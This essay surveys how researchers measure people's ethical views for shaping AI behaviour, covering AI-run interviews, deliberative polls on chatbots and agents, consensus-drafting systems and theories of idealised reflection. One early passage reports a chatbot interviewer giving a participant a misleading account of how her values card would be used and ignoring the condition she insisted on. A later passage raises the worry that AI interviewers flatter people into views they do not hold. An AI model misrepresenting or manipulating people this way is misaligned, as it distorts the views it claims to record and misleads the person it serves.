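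The first stage is also slanted, because the researchers treat statements such as "abortion is murder" as slogans and look for a personal value underneath. One published interview shows how this can lose part of a participant's view. The participant began by saying that abortion is murder and that the girl should not do it. After several questions about her own life and faith, the chatbot offered a card called "Religious Adherence", which told ChatGPT to help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She approved, but only for Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her and would not guide conversations with everyone. This was misleading, since the graph is meant to guide a model that everyone uses. She repeated that she agreed "only with fellow Christians", but the chatbot thanked her and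 ended the interview without revising the card.

Her opening statement was clearly an ethical view, but the card leaves out both that view and the condition she insisted on. The card may well be easier for others to accept, but the method failed her if the reason for consulting her was fairness.

### Interviewing at the scale of a survey

Developers can now interview as many people as a large survey would reach. Anthropic (2025) had its model Claude interview 1,250 people about AI in their work: 1,000 from a general range of occupations, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative professions. Claude drafted an interview plan from the research goals, and researchers edited it. Claude then held a text conversation of 10 to 15 minutes with each person, choosing its own follow-up questions, and later helped the researchers analyse the transcripts. About 97% of participants said the conversation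 had captured their thoughts well.

In December 2025 the company also invited all Claude users to take part in a similar interview. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 80,508 people in 159 countries did so within a week, in 70 languages. The interviewer asked everyone a set list of questions and adapted the follow-ups. Many people began by saying they wanted to be more productive. When the interviewer asked what that would make possible for them, some said they wanted more time with their families. A survey with a box for "productivity" would have recorded only the first answer. But a question about people's underlying hopes invites loftier answers, so the question itself may have produced part of the change.

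These interviews were about hopes and fears, and measured ethical views only in passing. The interviewer asked about positive visions before concerns, starting with what participants would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand. All participants already used Claude.

People's accounts of how they use AI also differed from Claude's usage records. In the first study, 65% of participants described AI's main role as working with them on a task rather than doing it for them, compared with 47% in Anthropic's data on actual conversations. Anthropic notes that the two groups may have differed, and that people may rework Claude's output after the chat ends. For later interviews, Anthropic tells participants that it may combine their answers with summaries of how they use Claude, and may compare the answers of people who take part more than once. Repeat interviews would be especially useful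 because they could show whether the method is reliable.

Academic researchers have run smaller but more controlled studies. In Germany, Wuttke and colleagues had AI models interview 571 people about migration, by voice or in writing, and told the models not to take a position or steer the respondents. Respondents who finished rated the interview at least as highly as an ordinary survey. The team had written and tested its instructions for GPT-4o. They also tried GPT-5, which OpenAI released shortly before the study, but it went off topic and asked far too many follow-up questions, so they kept GPT-4o for the written interviews. The same instructions may therefore produce a worse interviewer when the model changes.

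In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 students to a human or an AI interviewer. Both used the same chat window and interview guide. The AI was a small model that ran on the researchers' own computers. It asked more than twice as many questions and drew out about 65% more text. The researchers detected no difference in how specific the answers were, but with so few students they could have missed a gap of up to three-quarters of a point on a five-point scale. The interviews were about asking for help with academic work, a topic less likely than abortion to lead an interviewer to take sides.

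There is little evidence on whether AI interviewers sway people. Satisfaction can't show whether this happens, because a person may enjoy talking to an interviewer that flatters her into a view she didn't hold. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, lists humour, small talk and affirmation among the habits that may change how people respond, and describes the research as at an early stage. A direct test would randomly assign people to interviewers with different leanings, all instructed to seem neutral, and compare the views recorded at the end. Guven and colleagues' design would suit this test well if it used a larger sample and a moral topic.

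### When the reasons come afterwards

Everything so far assumes that the reasons people give are their real reasons. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, one of the researchers behind the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, is the best-known doubter. In an unpublished study from 2000, he and two colleagues told people about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once, use contraception and come to no harm. At first, 80% said that this was not OK. An interviewer then rebutted their reasons one by one. By the end, still only 32% said that it was OK, and some who still disapproved admitted that they couldn't say why. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding and argued that people usually judge by intuition and look for reasons afterwards.

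If he is right, an interviewer who writes down "because of the risk of birth defects" has learned little about what the person would say in a case without that risk.

*The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) disputes the finding. People may not believe that the affair was harmless, or may think it wrong to take such a risk even if it turned out well, as most of us think about drunk driving. If so, they had good reasons, which the interviewer refused to accept. When Royzman and colleagues excluded everyone who had a supporting reason of this kind, 14 people remained, and only three of them disapproved.

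Dumbfounding may also depend partly on effort. The lecture page *Moral Dumbfounding* describes an experiment by Haidt and Bjorklund in which half the participants did a distracting mental task while answering. They were dumbfounded more often, but their verdicts stayed the same. This fits Haidt's theory, since the verdicts apparently didn't depend on the reasoning. It also fits the idea that people have reasons but need to concentrate to put them into words, in which case a patient interviewer would get better answers than a combative one.

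A Swedish experiment is harder to explain away. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). Some people rated general principles, and others rated statements about current controversies, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. When people turned the page of the questionnaire, a lightly glued slip of paper came away and exposed reversed versions of some statements, next to their original ratings. The researchers then asked them to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which now meant the opposite of what they had intended.

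People noticed fewer than half of the reversals, even when the researchers counted everyone who claimed afterwards to have felt that something was wrong. 69% of participants missed at least one, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original position at least once. People with extreme ratings missed fewer reversals, but they still missed about a third. Those who said they held strong moral opinions did no better than anyone else. Psychologists call this effect choice blindness.

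The arguments were also convincing enough that an interviewer could not have told by listening which ones defended reversed answers. Three raters who didn't know the original answers read the transcripts and estimated where each speaker stood. Their estimates matched the reversed ratings at least as closely as their estimates for unaltered statements matched the real ratings.

This shows that a person can give fluent reasons for an answer without those reasons having led her to it. It doesn't show that people normally invent their reasons. The participants had a form in front of them with their own mark on it, and many of us would trust the form over our memory. Someone who sees merit on both sides of a question can also defend either side honestly.

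Hall and colleagues' interviewers summed up the supposed view in a question that began "so you do agree that", without arguing for it, and participants supplied the arguments themselves. An AI interviewer does something similar whenever it summarises what a participant has said and asks whether the summary is right. Her approval of a values card is therefore weaker evidence of her views than it looks. Researchers could measure how much weaker by showing some participants a card with one important point reversed and counting how many approve it.

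### Reasons a person stands behind

One reply is that the causes of a judgment matter less than the reasons a person endorses. Most people got their first moral views from their parents, but we don't usually think this makes the views their parents' rather than their own. If a woman condemns the siblings out of disgust, but thinks on reflection that disgust proves nothing and that harm is what counts, then an AI acting on her ethics should presumably look for harm. Keswani and colleagues similarly say that a model should capture people's considered rules and leave out the noise in how they apply them.

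The reply works better if the aim is to respect people's views than if it is to predict what they will think of the AI's decisions. Respecting their views depends on what they are willing to endorse. But the same woman may endorse the principle about harm and still be appalled when the AI follows it and approves of Julie and Mark.

An interviewer can reveal a conflict between a person's reason and their verdict by asking about a case in which the reason no longer applies. If someone objects to giving a heavy drinker a kidney because he might ruin it, the interviewer can ask about a man who gave up drinking ten years ago. If she still objects, she can change her reason or her verdict, and the researcher would learn more from either change than from her first answer.

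But endorsement has to mean more than agreeing at the time. Many of the people in the park would have endorsed their reversed opinions if asked on the spot. A designer would have better evidence if a person gave the same reason to a different interviewer a few weeks later, without being shown her first answer.

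## Measuring views after deliberation

Supporters of deliberation would measure a person's view only after she has learned about the issue and heard what other people think. People often improvise their survey answers. Suppose someone says that a chatbot should remember every conversation, then learns how companies use such records and changes her mind. Her second answer seems to reflect her view better, and she would probably agree. She still decides for herself, since she can hear all the arguments and give the same answer as before.

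People ordinarily have little reason to do this work. One citizen's opinion among millions hardly affects policy, so it makes sense to spend the time on something else. Political scientists call this rational ignorance. People also tend to talk about politics with those who already agree with them. A researcher who wants informed opinions therefore has to create the conditions for them.

### How a deliberative poll works

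The political scientist James Fishkin proposed the best-known method, deliberative polling, in 1988. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. The organisers draw a random sample of the population and give them a questionnaire. Participants then get a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, which a committee of people with different views has checked for balance. The organisers assign them at random to small groups, each with a moderator trained to hide their own opinions. Each group discusses the proposals and agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. After several rounds, usually over a long weekend, participants answer the same questionnaire again in private. Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without the briefing or discussions, so that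 the organisers can subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

Participants in a deliberative poll never vote or try to agree on a recommendation, as members of a citizens' assembly do. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes an assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, where 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. Officials can learn from this what the group could accept, but a designer who wants to measure individual views needs each person's answers before and after deliberation, which a deliberative poll records.

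According to Fishkin and colleagues, when organisers have separated the briefing from the discussion, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. Just posting people the briefing would be much cheaper, but it may not replace the discussion. Discussion may make people think harder about the information. Or people may change their minds because they find out what everyone else in the room believes, which would be a worse reason to trust the answers they give afterwards.

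### A weekend in Dallas

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States met in Dallas for a deliberative poll called America in One Room. They rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) before and after the weekend, and a control group of 844 voters answered the same questions at home. Fishkin and colleagues concentrated on 26 proposals that had sharply divided Republicans and Democrats. Some of the changes were very large:

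| Proposal | Party | In favour before | In favour after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Make undocumented immigrants leave before applying to live in the US | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Fund a savings bond for every newborn child | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

On other proposals, such as repealing the estate tax, neither party's average moved significantly. The control group hardly changed. Compared with that group, the parties moved significantly closer together, or ended up on the same side, on 20 of the 26 proposals.

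Not all of these were changes in ethical views. Democrats who turned against the $15 minimum wage worried that a single national figure ignored differences between regions. Someone can come to believe this without changing her view of what employers owe low-paid workers. A designer who wants to measure people's values, and can get the economics elsewhere, would do better to ask about values and economic beliefs separately.

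Ten months later, the opinions that the poll set out to measure had mostly reverted. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) scored each person's answers on the 26 proposals from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the participants' average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, but it was back up to 4.01 by July 2020. Across all five subjects discussed, the remaining effect seems to vanish when participants are compared with the control group. But a year after the event, 59.5% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden, compared with 44.6% of the control group. Participants had started out slightly more liberal, but Fishkin and colleagues argue that this doesn't explain the gap and that the weekend made people more engaged with politics.

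Fishkin and colleagues don't think it matters for a public consultation if participants' views change afterwards. They want to know what people think while the arguments are fresh, and they expect people to forget the arguments and return to their usual news sources. This is a good answer for a parliament that wants advice on a bill this month. It is less satisfactory for an AI that will act on the recorded views for years, because by the following summer many participants would be living with a system built on opinions they no longer held.

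### What should a chatbot remember?

Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, have used the method to ask how AI should behave. In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing chatbots by video, and another 1,108 answered only the questionnaires. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* that the share of American participants who opposed letting a chatbot use people's past conversations without telling them rose from 36% to 52% after deliberation. The share of Americans who wanted a chatbot to disclose that it was a bot in every reply fell from 34% to 19%, while support grew for occasional reminders or a notice when people sign up.

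Comparing participants with the control group shows how much of this came from the discussions. On a scale from 0 to 10, the American participants' support for using conversations without telling people fell by 0.97 points. The control group's support fell by almost 0.4 points without any discussion, so deliberation accounts for only about 0.6. Chang and colleagues compared the two groups' changes on 36 questions in each of the four countries, and 30 of these 144 comparisons were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about seven. Deliberation clearly had some effect, but the researchers couldn't detect one on most questions. They point out that an opinion people still hold after a weekend of hearing counterarguments is also a considered judgment.

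Only about 9% of the people who answered the first questionnaire went on to take part, and they were not always typical. In Germany, participants were about a point more opposed to romantic relationships with chatbots than the control group was before the discussions began. Weighting by age, gender and education may not remove a difference like that.

Later forums were about AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed 19 proposals in October 2024. They preferred to choose what an agent remembers instead of having its memory on by default. In November 2025, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for a forum with 503 people in the United States and India. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy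 Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were wary of letting agents handle medical or financial tasks, but more open to it if the agent needed the user's approval before finalising anything. They also favoured agents that adapt to local culture, and Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that they wanted agents to ask users about their culture instead of guessing it from their location or language. The lab planned another forum with more companies for 2026.

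Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on a Colorado law about algorithms that make decisions about people in areas such as housing and healthcare. The poll involved 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado. With 52 people, the margin of error on an even split is about 14 percentage points either way, so the Colorado sample could reveal only very large differences.

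These forums are the closest anyone has come to measuring considered views on AI across several countries, but they cover a limited range of views. The 2025 forum dealt with questions that the industry was considering as it developed agents. A participant who thought companies should not be building agents at all may have had little chance to say so. Some answers, such as wanting agents to remember one's preferences, may also be about convenience rather than ethics.

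### Statements a group can accept

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested a faster kind of deliberation in which people don't talk to one another directly. Their system, the Habermas Machine, was inspired by the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion on a question. A language model uses these opinions to draft several statements that the whole group might endorse, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system presents the statements with the best predicted support. Members then criticise the leading statement, the language model writes new versions in response, and the second model predicts the rankings again.

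The experiments' 5,734 participants rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased than those of human mediators. Just over 56% preferred the AI's statements, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), so the advantage was modest. Groups that used the system became less divided, unlike groups that only shared their opinions. The revised statements gave extra weight to critics in the minority, so majorities didn't simply get their way.

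A statement a group accepts is a poor record of what its members think. Suppose five people discuss whether a chatbot should report users who admit to crimes. One thinks it never should, one wants it to report shoplifters, and three want it to report only threats to life. All five might accept the statement "AI should protect privacy while taking threats to life seriously". A designer who recorded this as everyone's view would be wrong about two of them, and could not tell from the statement that the five had disagreed. The system is good at finding such wording because the researchers trained it to maximise the group's approval. To measure views, a designer would need the opinions members wrote at the start and the ratings they gave privately at the end.

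*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites an argument by Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never held that deliberation should aim at consensus. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation. Volpe's criticism matters more for measurement, because if a person's view moves towards a statement written to win her approval, she may have learned something from the other members, or she may just have liked the wording.

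Participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view, according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), by some of the same researchers. This is encouraging, but people can't report an influence they don't notice, and many people in the Swedish park experiment didn't notice that their own answers had been reversed.

Simulating the whole discussion would be cheaper still. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tests this against a 2017 deliberative poll on whether South Korea should finish building two nuclear reactors. The researchers built 498 AI agents from participants' answers to the first questionnaire. The agents did not reproduce the participants' starting opinions or how those opinions changed. Agents that debated did not consistently come closer to the real results than agents that reasoned alone.

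### Persuasion or pressure?

Discussion can make people more extreme. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this the law of group polarisation and gives two reasons. People in a like-minded group mostly hear arguments for the side they already favour, and they compare themselves with the others and move further in the group's direction to fit in. Deliberative polls use mixed groups and balanced briefings to counter the first effect, and private questionnaires to counter the second.

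This seems to work fairly well, though deliberation doesn't reliably bring people together. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) reanalysed two of Meta's forums. In the 2023 forum on chatbots, participants' answers became more spread out on only four of 44 questions. In a larger 2022 forum on the metaverse, they became more spread out on 28 of 71, compared with two of 71 in the control group. They also cite a review of 80 papers on deliberation, in which about as many papers found more polarisation as found less. For a researcher measuring views, more disagreement isn't necessarily a fault, since people may discover in discussion that they disagree more than they thought.

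Conformity is harder to rule out. If participants drift towards the average because they want to fit in, the result looks the same as if they had all been persuaded. Goyal and colleagues' test uses the order of people's answers. Suppose Ana rates a proposal 8 and Ben rates it 4. If both simply drift towards the middle, Ana might move to 7 and Ben to 5, but she will still be above him. If people are responding to arguments, some pairs should swap places. Kendall's tau measures this:

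tau = (share of pairs that keep their order) − (share of pairs that swap)

In the 2023 forum, the median tau was 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for the control group. With ties broken at random, that corresponds to about 34% of pairs swapping order among people who deliberated and 31% among people who just answered twice. The participants' order changed more than the control group's on 41 of the 44 questions, so the effect is consistent, but it is small compared with the change that happened without any deliberation.

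Swaps can happen without good arguments. If the weekend had left everyone confused and answering at random, tau would have fallen much further. The test could also miss conformity within each small group. If Ana's group talks her down to 5 and Ben's group talks him up to 7, they will swap places even though each only went along with their group.

Goyal and colleagues found some evidence that a participant's group affects their opinion. They studied another online deliberation, held in 2021 with 38 American colleges and other institutions, and had a language model score 6,232 statements as opposed (0), neutral (1) or supportive (2) towards the proposal under discussion. When the average statement in a group was half a point more supportive, the group's average opinion rose by a further 0.8 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Participants who had said nothing about the proposal moved in the same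 direction, though a little less. The link was stronger in groups whose members justified their positions. This may be because people respond to reasons, but the justification score recorded whether speakers gave examples or anecdotes, so participants may partly have been responding to good stories.

These results are correlations, and Goyal and colleagues warn that the briefing may have changed people's minds before they spoke. But if the discussions caused even part of the change, the method has a reliability problem, because the organisers assigned people to groups at random and the same person could have left a different group with a different considered view.

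A few confident speakers can make this worse by deciding which arguments a group hears. Stanford's platform uses an automated moderator that limits each turn to 45 seconds, shows a queue and prompts people who have not volunteered to speak. Even so, about 28% of participants said nothing on a typical proposal in the 2021 deliberation. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* cites a study in which participants rated the platform's discussions about as highly as those with human moderators. But *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) finds that people who haven't tried such discussions are less willing to join a deliberation if AI does the organisers' work, and expect it to be of lower quality. An automated moderator may therefore make discussions fairer but also change who takes part.

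The briefing could also push everyone in one direction. In Dallas, participants moved left on immigration and right on the economy, so the organisers don't seem to have favoured one party throughout. But the briefing could still have leaned left on immigration and right on the economy, and a committee might overlook a slant that all its members share. A more convincing test would be to have two committees with opposite leanings write separate briefings, give each briefing to half the groups, and check whether both halves reach the same views.

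### When is a changed view a better one?

People who support deliberation usually assume that people's answers are better after deliberating than before. *DeliberationBench* (2026), for example, uses the opinion changes in four American deliberative polls as a standard for judging how chatbots influence people's opinions. This standard is sensible if deliberation improved the participants' opinions, but the benchmark can't show that it did. A designer also can't judge improvement by whether people moved closer to what experts or the designer believe. As Baum argued about the wisdom of crowds, that would mean choosing an ethics in advance.

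The easiest cases are those where someone corrects a factual mistake. If a person supports letting a chatbot use old conversations because she believes the company deletes them every night, and then learns that it keeps them, her new answer is better by her own standards. Participants in the 2024 forum did understand AI somewhat better afterwards, although they still struggled with technical matters such as why it produces false information. A researcher could check whether the people who learned the most were also the ones who changed their minds. If people who learned nothing changed their views just as much, something other than the facts was probably responsible.

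Many changes of view involve no factual mistake, and the best judge of those is probably the person herself. Asking her the same question ten months later isn't enough. If she has returned to her original answer, she may have forgotten arguments that she would still find convincing, or she may no longer be influenced by a group she never really agreed with. A researcher could remind her of the main arguments on both sides, show her both of her earlier answers without saying which came first, and ask which one she stands by. If most people chose the answer they gave after deliberating, the fading of opinions after Dallas would look like ordinary forgetting. If most chose the answer they gave before, a designer who consulted them out of fairness should use that one, however well informed the other was.

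## What people would think after ideal reflection

A weekend of briefings and discussion corrects only some of the mistakes in a person's views. Suppose a woman thinks hospitals should put heavy drinkers last in the queue for kidneys. She wrongly believes that alcohol destroys any transplanted kidney within a year. Her father drank, and she has never forgiven him. She also thinks hospitals should treat everyone who damaged their own health alike, yet she would put smokers ahead of drinkers. If somebody pointed all this out, she would want to correct it, and she would probably object to an AI that kept acting on her old answer.

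This is the case for measuring a person's idealised view, the one she would hold under better conditions. The corrections come from her own standards. She already thinks that false beliefs, old grudges and contradictions shouldn't decide who gets a kidney, so nobody has to tell her how much drinking should matter. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives a simpler example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him the box he asked for wouldn't get him what he wants.

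History gives some support to the argument. Many people once thought slavery was normal, and Yudkowsky suspects that some practice we find ordinary will horrify later generations as slavery horrifies us. An AI that followed present opinion would help to preserve that practice.

### What to improve, and how far

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls described a method he called reflective equilibrium. A person starts from her considered judgments, the ones she makes calmly and confidently, with nothing to gain from the answer. She then looks for principles that explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, she can give up either, and she goes back and forth until the two fit. If she only makes her existing opinions consistent, she changes little. Rawls was more interested in a demanding version, in which she also weighs the serious alternatives and the arguments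 for each, though he doubted anyone could complete it. Even in this version, she keeps her own character, memory and intelligence, and makes every revision herself.

At the other extreme, Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-ethical fact, can imagine them all vividly, has no personal stake or attachments, and is perfectly consistent, but is otherwise a normal human being. Hardly anything of the original person remains, since her family, friends and history no longer play any part. Adam Smith had a similar idea in the eighteenth century. Kauppinen's *Fittingness and Idealization* quotes his claim that only the feelings of an "impartial and well-informed spectator" give a precise measure of which feelings are fitting.

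Accounts of informed preferences fall between these two. In 1979 Richard Brandt proposed that a person's rational desires are those that survive cognitive psychotherapy, his term for bringing the relevant facts to mind repeatedly and vividly. He limited these to facts that the science of her day could supply. John Harsanyi, whose distinction between subjective and ethical preferences came up earlier, set a more demanding standard. He thought a person's true preferences are those she would have with all the relevant facts, the most careful reasoning and a state of mind suited to rational choice. She keeps her own tastes and aims except where they depended on a mistake. But Harsanyi also wanted to exclude antisocial preferences such as sadism and envy, whether or not she would agree.

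Brandt and Harsanyi developed these tests mainly to determine what is good for a person. Extending them to ethical views is natural, because a false belief about kidneys distorts someone's view about fairness as easily as it distorts their plans for their own life.

Among proposals that start from actual people, Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition idealizes them the most. It is what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together. Much of the result depends on people's wish to be better. In one example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind finds that he hates Steve, but also that he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a wish that would grow stronger over the years. Yudkowsky concludes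 that killing Steve would not be helping Fred.

Yudkowsky calls the gap between a person and their idealised view "distance". At a short distance, Fred would readily agree with the view once someone explained it. At a medium distance he would need a long education first, and at a long distance he would find it incomprehensible. The view then keeps only Fred's starting point and his own sense of which changes would be improvements. Yudkowsky intended the result as a first step, in which the AI would work out what system people wanted next. He said openly that the plan was unfinished, and the essay includes a note that part of it had gone out of date in two days.

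### Why this is still measurement

Working out what a person would think after ideal reflection requires their present views and a procedure for moving from them. Similarly, a surveyor corrects a steel tape's reading on a hot day because the metal has expanded, and the correction is part of measuring only because there is a reading to correct. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that models each person's mind in detail, then adds knowledge or a year of thinking to the model, or watches it grow up over fifty years.

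A procedure can be called an idealisation of a person's views even if it ignores them. Yudkowsky points out that someone could imagine replacing a person, Fred, with a potted plant, interpret the waving of its leaves, and call the result Fred's volition. A reasonable test is whether people could reach different answers because they started with different views. Reflective equilibrium passes this test, but Firth's ideal observer fails it because the observer would give the same verdict whoever the designer started with, so there would be no need to consult anyone.

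The procedure starts from people's present views, so it also inherits any errors in how researchers recorded them. If a researcher mistook a woman's prediction for her ethical view, her idealised self would start from an opinion she never held. Researchers also can't compare the output with the views of a fully informed person, because nobody has met one. They can test only small changes, such as by telling the woman the truth about alcohol and transplants and asking her again. The effects of larger changes would have to be predicted, probably by an AI.

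### One woman, two orders of argument

Suppose a woman is equally confident that a self-driving car should cause as few deaths as possible and that it should never kill someone who was in no danger. These convictions conflict when the brakes fail, five people are in the road, and the car could swerve onto the pavement and kill one person there instead.

Say she first hears an argument about odds. If she didn't know which of the six people she was, she would have five chances in six of being in the road, so she would want the car to swerve. She decides that the number of deaths settles the matter. Then someone asks about a surgeon who could kill a healthy visitor and use his organs to save five patients. She still thinks this is wrong, but her reason is now that people would stop going to hospitals and more would die. She comes to see her conviction about bystanders as a useful rule of thumb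 that doesn't apply to the car.

Suppose instead that she considers the surgeon case first. She is appalled, and concludes that nobody may kill a bystander to rescue others. When she hears the argument about odds, she replies that it shows what she would want for herself, but that wanting to be rescued doesn't entitle her to have a stranger killed for it. She keeps her conviction about numbers only for choices among people already in danger, so she concludes that the car must stay on the road.

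Both versions of her have heard the same arguments and made no factual mistake, and each can explain where the other went wrong. If each keeps her view after hearing the other's explanation, both endpoints are stable, and we can't choose between them by having her reflect further.

In 2012, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman reported that the order in which people read moral dilemmas affected their verdicts, and that the effect was about as large for professional philosophers as for others. The order also influenced which general principles the philosophers later endorsed. These effects appeared within a single questionnaire, so they might not last through years of thought. But the philosophers already knew this type of dilemma well, so it seems less likely that study alone would remove the effects.

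If both endpoints are stable, the woman has two idealised views, and a designer can determine her answer by choosing the order of the arguments. Choosing the order at random makes the method unreliable, because the same person could get a different result each time. Averaging the results doesn't help either when there is no middle option, as when a car must either swerve or not. Yudkowsky calls this unpredictability "spread" and wants the AI to leave options open where it is large. Different starting designs for the AI might also settle on different final methods, and he would accept any of them that led to a good world. That may be enough for someone who wants a good outcome, but it doesn't settle which of the two views is the woman's own.

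*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes a similar difficulty in judging what is good for a person. If someone's preferences depend on which life she chooses, they can't give her a stable standard for choosing.

### Can one adviser weigh many lives?

One mind may be unable to hold full information. In 1994 the philosopher David Sobel considered an imaginary adviser, a fully informed version of a person, who compares all the lives that person might lead. He argued that nobody could know what each of her possible first kisses would be like, because after a few of them she could no longer experience a kiss as someone who had never been kissed. As Gwern explains in *Against utilitarianism*, Sobel considered two ways the adviser might learn about the lives. If she lives them one after another, the earlier lives would affect how she experiences the later ones. If she forgets each life before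 starting the next, she avoids that problem, but her verdicts may contradict one another, and she then needs some way of weighing them.

Connie Rosati made a related argument in 1995. Norlin's (1995) review of her paper describes someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity. To appreciate both from the inside, the idealized self advising this person would have to be so changeable that it had no character of its own on which to base a preference. Rosati also doubted that the adviser's opinion would matter to the person. A woman with little empathy may not care what an empathetic version of herself thinks, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie because an imaginary self craves it.

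Peter Railton had tried to close this gap by asking what the adviser would want the actual person to want, given her situation. Shemmer (2011) replies in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that the adviser then needs some standard for adapting its own desires to hers. He imagines an informed self who converts to a religion when the evidence permits conversion but doesn't require it. The convert would like the original person to convert too, but it would still be unreasonable for her to do so.

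These objections have decent replies. Norlin notes that Rosati doesn't prove such an adviser impossible, and that her arguments don't apply to accounts that require only as much information as a person can take in. Gwern thinks Sobel demands a judge who never errs, which no moral theory could supply. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati by counting a person's ideals among their motivations, so the adviser starts from who they want to be as well as who they are.

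Sobel's objection is also weaker for most ethical views than for well-being. To judge a rule for self-driving cars, a person needs a good idea of what injury and bereavement are like and how often each rule would cause them, but she doesn't need to have lived every life. The objection would apply in full to an AI that planned to reorganise whole societies.

### If it is her view, why correct it?

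David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who bases value on people's attitudes should idealise those attitudes at all. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) explains Enoch's argument using the example of a watch. Putting in a new battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch would always be right, and there would be no such reason to fix it. Similarly, improving a person's moral judgment makes sense if it tracks some independent truth. But if the aim is to find out what the person thinks, their current judgment would seem to be the answer.

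Sobel replies with an example about ice cream. To find out which flavour someone likes best, a careful tester lets her rinse her mouth between samples and changes the order in which she tries them. Her favourite depends only on her own taste, but the precautions still help because they give her an accurate impression of each flavour. A desire based on a false picture of something isn't really a desire for the thing as it is. The woman who put drinkers last believed their new kidneys would fail within a year, so she was judging imaginary patients, and the facts would let her judge the real ones. Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

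Sobel's argument is more convincing where the correction concerns facts or a failure of imagination, but his rationale doesn't cover everything on Yudkowsky's list. Fifty more years of growing up would change what the woman cares about as well as what she knows, so a designer who includes them needs another reason. If the reason is that an older, wiser person would be closer to the moral truth, the designer is using her judgment as evidence of that truth, as Enoch's watch is evidence of the time, and might as well look for better evidence.

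### Choosing the procedure

Baum objects that "idealised" doesn't describe any one procedure. He asks whether the person should reflect alone or in a group, for how long, and what to do if contradictions remain. Yudkowsky prefers to imagine people growing up together, partly because he thinks social life encourages niceness. Baum answers that groups are prone to groupthink and to favouring their own members, and that individuals working largely alone produced much of the best moral philosophy.

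The designer could let the woman choose how to reflect, but her opinions about that may contain the mistakes that reflection was supposed to remove. If her upbringing taught her to distrust foreign books, she will ask for a reading list without any. The designer could ask what procedure she would choose after reflecting, but that reflection would need a procedure too. To try to avoid this circularity, Yudkowsky would first work out what she would think if she knew more and thought faster, and only then ask that version of her what counts as wisdom.

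This helps, because few people object to knowing more. But it doesn't supply a single answer, since a person can learn the same facts in different orders and reach different conclusions, as the two versions of the car owner did. There is also no obvious point at which to stop. A person might reverse after ten years what she concluded after one, and a mind that knew every relevant fact might have so little in common with her that its verdict would seem like a stranger's.

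### The philosopher who would end humanity

Baum also argues that reflection can make a person's ethics worse. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, who holds that it is wrong to have children. Benatar reasons that any harm to people from being brought into existence is bad, but that any benefit to them doesn't count as good in the same way. If so, having children can be bad but never good, and humanity should die out with the present generation. Few people want this, so Baum presumes that Benatar didn't either before he thought about it carefully, and concludes that Benatar's earlier common-sense view would have been the better one to record.

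The presumption is plausible, but Baum offers no evidence for it. Calling something "worse" also requires a standard, as Baum himself insists when others call a crowd "wise". Most people would find the conclusion terrible, but that only shows what they think, and Benatar would say they haven't thought about it enough. Benatar already holds this view, so a designer who simply asked him would record it too, and in his case the example doesn't favour asking over idealising.

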